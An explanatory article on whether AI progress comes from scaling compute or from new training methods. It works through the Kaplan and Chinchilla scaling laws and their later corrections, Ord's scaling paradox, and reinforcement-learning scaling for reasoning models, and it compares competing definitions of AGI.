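# Scaling versus algorithmic research in AI, and whether emergent capabilities can be predicted

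## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved because developers train and run them with more computation and because researchers find better methods and data. Developers and researchers disagree about how much each has contributed, whether anyone can forecast what a larger system will be able to do, and whether adding computation to today's designs will eventually produce a machine with general intelligence. Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

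### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, then adds up the products and passes on a result. Kimi K3, the largest model available for public download as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Because the network works on numbers, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer"), and gives each kind of token a number. Training then runs as a guessing exercise. The model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose the text reads "I take my coffee with milk". If the model gave "milk"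 a probability of one half, the penalty is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it gave "milk" one chance in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The average penalty over all T tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

A lower loss means better predictions. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, then makes those changes. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains every next token. Developers call this stage pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

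Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training or running a model takes. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. The loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and scaling laws are the formulas researchers fit to this trend.

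Models trained to predict the next token also learn other skills. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described an example from the days of GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. He saw a model continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, although that exact exercise was not in its training data.

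A newly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute. In the simplest form, the model receives a grade only after it reaches an answer, which may take thousands of steps, and training applies that grade to every step.

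Inference is running a model after training, and it also uses compute. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering, use far more inference compute than earlier models did.

### Recipes and benchmarks

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in quality because their recipes differ. A recipe is everything about how developers train a model except its scale: the architecture, the selection of data, the optimiser (the rule that uses the loss to update the parameters) and other settings.

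The architecture is the plan for how the units connect. Nearly all leading language models build on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central device, attention, calculates how much each token should draw on every other token in view. In "the keys to the cabinet were missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet", and attention lets the network connect the verb to "keys" directly. Transformers also let chips process all positions of a training text at once, whereas earlier recurrent networks processed them in order. So the transformer is a better method, and much of its value comes from letting developers use more compute.

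Data selection can matter as much as architecture. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 was trained on a small, narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. Both the amount and the variety of text changed between the two models, so it is hard to say which caused the improvement.

Researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on tasks that people care about are called downstream performance, to distinguish them from the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations and over 80% on a test of graduate-level science by late 2025. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which strong test results often overstate how useful a system is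 in practice. Some models were trained on the test questions, and many benchmarks cover only a narrow set of tasks.

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a programming example of the gap in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). A model with excellent test scores can fix one bug but introduce another, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second. He suspected that companies design some of their reinforcement learning with the benchmarks in mind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a more general objection that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that a model can gain skill from enough training data without any general capacity to reason.

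A benchmark may also test more than the model itself. A commercial product usually wraps the model in other software that lets it search the web, run code or call on other models. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use. They concede that, awkwardly, this makes a model seem more intelligent when it has better software around it. A benchmark score may therefore rise partly because of this software, as well as any change in compute or recipe.

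### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about scaling often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

One question is what has driven progress so far. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) credit large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a method yields per unit of compute). Few people would dispute that list, but it is hard to divide the credit among the three, for the reason that the transformer illustrates.

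Another question is whether a developer can forecast what a model will be able to do before training it with ten times the compute of the last one. Forecasting the model's loss is different from forecasting its downstream performance, since a developer cannot tell from a loss of, for example, 1.9 alone whether the model can find a flaw in a proof. The discussion of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, is part of this question.

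The last is about the destination, and asks whether scaling will reach general intelligence.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Compute could account for most of the progress to date and still run into a limit next year. Researchers could predict test scores accurately and find that they level off well below human level. Scaling could also reach general intelligence without anyone being able to say in advance which abilities will appear at which model size. Someone who believes that "scaling works" may mean any of these claims.

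### Scaling in the narrow and the broad sense

The word "scaling" adds to the confusion because it has two senses. In the narrow sense, it means using more parameters, data and pretraining compute without changing the training recipe. In the broad sense, it means using more compute of any kind, including for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning when the model is used.

A developer might give a pretrained model ten times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor had, using mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The result is a reasoning model that solves many problems its predecessor failed, with the same parameter count and pretraining text. In the broad sense of the term, this is clearly scaling, since the developer spent more compute and got a better model. Under the narrow sense, it is new research, because somebody had to design the training stage,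 write the problems and graders, and find settings under which the training worked. People who agree on all these facts can therefore still disagree about whether scaling produced the gain.

Sutskever and Amodei both describe developers putting large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning (RL), but only Amodei calls this scaling. Sutskever told Patel "I wouldn't even call it scaling", because he thinks the question is whether anyone has found a more productive use of the compute. He regards pretraining as one recipe that happened to benefit from scale, and dates an "age of scaling" from roughly 2020 to 2025, after which research becomes central again. Amodei told Patel three months later that Anthropic sees "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He takes this as confirming a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new techniques matter little and only a handful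 of factors count.

He remembers listing seven such factors, of which only three are scaling in the narrow sense: raw compute, the quantity of data and the length of training. The other four belong to the recipe. They are the quality and breadth of the data, a training objective that lets the model keep improving with more compute, and two items about numerical stability. Someone who uses the narrow sense could accept the whole list and count those four as research.

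However, part of the disagreement would remain even if Sutskever and Amodei used the same terms, because they have different expectations about what machines will do. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever clarified after the interview that scaling current technology will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing. Amodei puts the chance of his "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

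The same ambiguity affects summaries of recent history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pretraining. A reader could take this as evidence that research has replaced scaling or that scaling has extended beyond pretraining. Shah and colleagues use a still wider category, the "current paradigm", which includes the scaling of compute and data, learning and search, and algorithmic innovation. Their view that nothing fundamental in this paradigm caps AI at human level therefore covers more than scaling.

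### What counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means the ability to do most cognitive work at human level or above. Definitions differ in their details, so a system could meet one but not another.

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book whose definition also required "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built.

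Later authors have tried to make the term measurable. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted domains, following a standard theory of human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against averaging the domains, because general intelligence requires sufficient competence in all of them and great strength in one should not make up for near-absence in another. If only the weakest domain counted, GPT-5 would score zero because of its result on long-term memory storage.

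The standard also depends on which humans a system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system in each of ten faculties with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Shah and colleagues plan for a much more demanding level, "Exceptional AGI", which matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Economic usefulness is a separate matter. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure human-level cognition and do not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

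The choice of definition can also serve an interest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) audits "Levels of AGI", the Google DeepMind framework from which the "Exceptional" level comes. It notes that a laboratory that builds AI systems has a material stake in how the framework rates them, and that no outside body verifies the ratings. It also finds that the well-educated-adult definition omits autonomous agency without stating this as a position, although the book for which Legg supplied the term "AGI" had included autonomy in the concept.

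### Why the answers matter

A lot of money depends on the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest data-centre companies are committing hundreds of billions a year to capital spending. In the same article, Amodei explained that Anthropic spends more cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. Sutskever told Patel that one reason scaling attracts investors is that a company enlarging a proven recipe knows it will get something for its money, while a company hiring researchers to look for a new one does not. If progress depends mainly on new recipes, some of the money going into data centres might do more good in research, although researchers also need compute for their experiments.

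How long progress can last depends on its inputs. Sutskever stressed that pretraining will eventually run out of text. Shah and colleagues judged it plausible that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency would keep growing at close to their historical rates until 2030. They added that the risks they plan for would become less pressing if progress within the current paradigm stalled, and that many of their safety plans would no longer apply if a different paradigm replaced the current one.

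Safety planning also depends directly on predicting capabilities. Shah and colleagues propose setting thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, forecasting when a model will cross them, and preparing safeguards by that date. This works only if abilities grow without large sudden jumps as compute and research effort increase, which they state as an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Developers can be unsure what even a finished model can do. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

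## How prediction error falls as compute, parameters and data grow

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the first scaling laws that developers widely used for planning. The team, mostly at OpenAI and including Amodei, trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law in each of compute, parameters and data, which means that doubling a given quantity always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. For parameters, that factor was about 0.95, whether the model started with one million parameters or a hundred million, as long as it had enough text. The trend in compute held over a hundred-million-fold range. The shape of the network mattered much less, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a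 few percent.

A developer usually knows the compute budget in advance and has to divide it between model size and training text. A larger model needs more compute per token, so it can train on less text within the same budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. In their results, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

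Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models. In one of their methods, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models were too small for the budget and larger ones saw too little text. The best model size and the best amount of text both grew as roughly C^0.5, so a developer who doubles one should double the other. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and beat it on nearly every task they tried.

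### One formula for size and text

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to the final losses of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what comes after "my sister's name is". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

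For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the text term is 0.25, so the predicted loss is about 1.99. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is about 1.94. Gopher's main problem was too little text, so Chinchilla was made smaller and trained on more. The two models used similar amounts of training compute. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is roughly 6ND, or 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

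A model with a loss of 1.99 assigns the correct next token an average probability of 13.6% (using the geometric mean), and lowering the loss to 1.94 raises this to 14.4%. If the irreducible loss is 1.69, a perfect predictor would reach only about 18%.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The same formula gives the best division of any budget. Once a developer has fixed C and chosen N, the amount of text has to be C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

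L = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b

As N grows, the size term falls and the text term rises. The lowest loss lies where a small change in N makes these effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

and solving it together with C = 6ND gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

If a and b are equal, both powers are one half, and size and text should grow together. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit gives 0.46 for size and 0.54 for text. Putting the best N and D back into the formula shows that both terms shrink at the same rate:

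L − E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the published values, the exponent is about 0.154, so using ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and using a hundred times cuts it by about half.

A developer does not have to hit the best model size exactly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Many developers deliberately go further and train small models on far more text than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. The rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model.

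### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that for Gopher's compute budget, the formula fitted on the main dataset recommended 40 billion parameters, while the valley method on another dataset recommended 73 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla near the upper end of that range.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they read 240 data points off a chart in the original paper, taking size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these points poorly. Its error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500. A member of that team later confirmed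 that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which produced such small numbers that the program stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the formula less accurate still, because it inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

The table compares the published constants with the refitted ones. Putting each set into the formula gives the predicted losses and the effect of extra compute.

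| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 406.4/N^0.34 | 482.0/N^0.348 |
| Text term | 410.7/D^0.28 | 2,085.4/D^0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

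The refit removes the conflict with the other methods and with Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) then altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its main conclusion, so the advice to increase model size and training text in equal proportion looks solid.

The irreducible loss is much less certain. Both formulas give similar losses for existing models, but they disagree about how much further the loss could fall. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the irreducible loss according to the published constants, but only 0.16 above it according to the refit. Researchers can't observe the irreducible loss directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends, and a small change in the fit can change the estimate a lot.

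### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

When compute grows a thousandfold, the best model size grows about 155-fold under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73, but only about 32-fold under Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

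Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding Kaplan's set-up and correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They began from Kaplan's raw estimate of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 with a later adjustment for batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update). These are the exponents they measured on a large web dataset:

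| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Warm-up and last layer corrected, optimiser tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for a small share of the compute in a large model but most of it in the smallest ones. Leaving it out understated the smallest models' compute by up to 90%, so they looked much smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster than it did as compute increased.

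The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for all models. That was as much text as a small model on a small compute budget should have seen in its whole training, so such models had to train for longer than was ideal just to finish the warm-up. As a result, small budgets seemed to need a lot of text, and larger ones only a little more. The batch size caused a similar problem, because the smallest models got only a few hundred updates with half a million tokens in each batch.

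Hoffmann's explanation accounted for little of the gap. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without any learning-rate decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's formula to exclude these parameters and used it to generate artificial results for models of the sizes Kaplan had used. Fitting a power law to those results gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, even though they came from Hoffmann's formula. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all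 parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The two explanations overlap, since the parameters Kaplan left out make up a larger share of small models, and both groups endorsed Hoffmann's answer.

The straight lines in Kaplan's graphs were real, but part of their slope came from choices that mattered only for small models. The error this caused grew when developers extended the lines to models a hundred times larger. As a result, Gopher was four times too large for its compute budget. Small models are also hard to tune, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that no scaling law appears when researchers try too few settings at each model size.

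### One law for each recipe

Even a correctly measured scaling law describes one way of training, and its exponents may carry over to another method while its constants do not. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in hidden tokens over several passes, whereas ordinary models predict one token after another. The best model size and amount of text again grew at equal rates, but for a given amount of compute, the best diffusion model was trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule gives and was correspondingly smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a study in which a higher-quality dataset lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Using 20 tokens per parameter for every model and dataset would therefore repeat, in a milder form, the mistake Gopher's builders made with Kaplan's rule.

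The mathematical form of the law can also cause prediction errors. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted several formulas to runs with a fixed ratio of text to parameters and used them to predict runs with other ratios. On a measure where 1 is a perfect prediction, Kaplan's formula averaged 0.50 and Hoffmann's 0.78. So even the better formula loses accuracy when the new model's ratio differs from that of the models used to fit it.

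Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws had to fail at some scale. Their compute law predicted ever lower losses, but their allocation added training data so slowly that their data law implied those losses were unreachable. They calculated that the two laws would contradict each other at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly that much compute two years later. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their own rule may still recommend models that are too big, because the best model size in their experiments grew slightly more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law predicts. They also had only two comparable large runs to check the rule against.

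### Ord's scaling paradox

These laws helped to persuade companies to spend enormous sums on larger models. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), asked why, since the laws can also be read as describing terrible returns. Kaplan's law for compute has an exponent of 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Every equal percentage cut in the loss multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so steady progress needs exponentially more compute. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he granted that the law had held over many orders of magnitude, but called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

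The factor of a million depends on treating the whole loss as error that a better model could remove. Kaplan's law has no floor, so it allows a loss of 2 to fall to 1 with enough compute, which would be impossible with a floor of 1.7 or 1.8. Pearce and Song identify the missing floor as one reason why Kaplan's exponent for compute is so much smaller than the one that follows from Chinchilla. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute with Hoffmann's published constants and about 50 times with the refit, far less than a million. Ord's argument still holds in a weaker form, since three successive halvings would take more than 100,000 times the compute.

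Users care more about what a language model can do than about its loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that small decreases in loss near its floor might represent a significant improvement in quality. They compared the loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show the inventions behind it. A small decrease could matter this much because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are either easy to predict or impossible to guess. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a piece of reasoning right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.002, but the model now usually succeeds at reasoning it usually failed at before.

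The formulas put Chinchilla's loss 0.03 to 0.06 below Gopher's, a difference of at most 3% of the total. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Its score was higher than professional-level forecasters had expected any model to reach by June 2023. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of harder tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. But Chinchilla did slightly worse than Gopher in four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and gained less than two points on one common-sense test. Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimiser and a few other details, so not all of the improvement came from the new balance of model size and training text.

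I would not call the paradox solved by this.

The reply shows that small changes in loss can be valuable, but not whether further reductions will be worth what they cost. Ord accepts that they might be. When the scaling laws appeared, the largest training runs were still so cheap that companies could spend thousands of times more, and a system able to do a large share of human work would be worth almost any amount spent on it. Income from better models could also grow faster than the loss falls. He argues that the improvement has come from a very large increase in inputs, so it matters how long those inputs can keep growing.

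### Text, chips, power and money

Under Kaplan's rule, a hundredfold increase in compute required only about 3.5 times as much text, so the supply of text seemed a minor concern. Under Chinchilla's rule, the same increase requires ten times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, or 150 times what Chinchilla used. Ord's essay cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, the ideal amount of text doubles every year. Small models trained to be cheaper to run need even more text for their size.

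The best sources of training text run short first. Chinchilla was trained on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only about a fifth of the available news articles. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their conclusions to training runs that make less than one full pass over the data, and they treat every token as new in their formula. The formula therefore can't be used to estimate the value of repeating a page or of adding synthetic text written by another model. Either could extend the supply of training data, but a developer would have to measure by how much.

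If the text stays fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the refit formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for an infinitely large model, because the text term does not shrink. Returns diminish well before that limit, and faster than they would if the text also grew. Starting from Chinchilla, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.053 if text and model size grow together, and by 0.045 if only model size grows. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.035 in the first case and 0.020 in the second.

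Chips and electricity limit C, although neither appears in the formula. With the same hardware and training time, ten times the compute needs ten times the chips and power. Developers already use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for a single pretraining run, so one or two more tenfold increases would require millions unless each chip did more work or the run lasted longer. More efficient hardware reduces the extra chips and power needed, but not the number of operations required under the scaling law.

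Money sets a similar limit. Suppose a training run costs $300 million, in line with the hundreds of millions that Fortune reported for developing a leading system. At constant prices, a run with ten times the compute would cost $3 billion, a hundred times would cost $30 billion, and a thousand times would cost $300 billion. The last figure is comparable to the combined annual capital investment of the largest data-centre companies. With enough new text, that $300 billion run would remove between 65% and 71% of the reducible loss.

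## How reasoning models opened new uses for compute

By 2024, another tenfold increase in pretraining compute had become very expensive, but developers could use compute in two other ways. They could train a pretrained model further with extensive reinforcement learning (RL), and they could let it write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. OpenAI did both with o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which it announced in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

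### How rewards lead to long reasoning

This kind of training needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model make 16 attempts at each problem. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt is then 0.75 above average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same grade, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

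Training makes models check their own arithmetic more often, because an attempt that includes such a check is more likely to end with the right result. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. The procedure doesn't require long answers, but all of these habits use tokens. Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), reports that the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, and that the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Khatri and colleagues had to stop overlong attempts by inserting a sentence telling the model that its time was up.

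GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI also published two charts in which o1's accuracy rose steadily each time compute grew by a given factor, one for compute used in RL and the other for compute used to think before answering.

A developer can also spend inference compute on more attempts. When OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, o1's score rose from 74% to 83%. With 1,000 answers and a trained scoring function to choose among them, it rose to 93%, a gain of 19 points for about a thousand times the compute of a single attempt. How the submissions are chosen also matters. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 of its candidate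 programs at random would have scored 156.

RL took little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) for R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. That was 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining. Developers therefore had room to increase RL compute quickly, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1.

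### A scaling law with a ceiling

Pretraining laws predict a loss, which falls towards a floor. A score on checkable problems can't go above 100%, and it may level off well before that. Khatri and colleagues describe it with this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed, and R₀ is the starting value of the curve. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the curve has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply it rises.

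Suppose a model starts with a score of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6 and a slope B of 1. At the midpoint compute it scores 0.40. The next tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points, and the one after that adds fewer than four. The table compares this recipe with two others that have a higher ceiling, one of which needs five times the compute to reach its midpoint.

| RL compute | Ceiling 0.6 | Ceiling 0.7 | Ceiling 0.7, slower start |
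|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe's midpoint | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 10 times that | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 100 times that | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

A developer who compared the first and last recipes in small experiments would choose the wrong one. In real training runs, Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling on its performance. Processing more problems in each batch had the same effect.

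The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. One of the largest improvements came from reducing a numerical mismatch. The software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model gave slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Computing the last layer at higher precision reduced this difference and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curves, extra compute could not have closed that gap. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

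No single choice sets the ceiling, though. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Most versions reached a similar ceiling, even the one without the extra numerical precision. Pretraining also affects the result, since the law holds for one fixed model and set of problems. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute.

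The team tested the curve's predictive power by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extending it to 100,000. The model's results closely matched the prediction. But the extrapolation only doubled the compute, while Kaplan and colleagues' compute trend covered a hundred-million-fold range. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the saturating curve with a law that has no ceiling, under which scores rise by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. Scores usually level off only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford. A close fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence about where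 the ceiling is.

### What reasoning training was worth

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This ratio, called the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, although the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute.

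Part of this gain comes from inference compute. Epoch compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and concluded that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about 3.2. But the extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, and a different token limit would have given a different split. The comparison also assumes that 3.7 differs from 3.5 only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

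The estimates have other weaknesses. Epoch had few models to fit, some may have seen the test questions in training, and the method left out other improvements to recipes. The estimated gain also depends heavily on the task. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on the science questions. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined, and they barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and this training works best on such questions, so the average probably overstates the gain in ordinary work.

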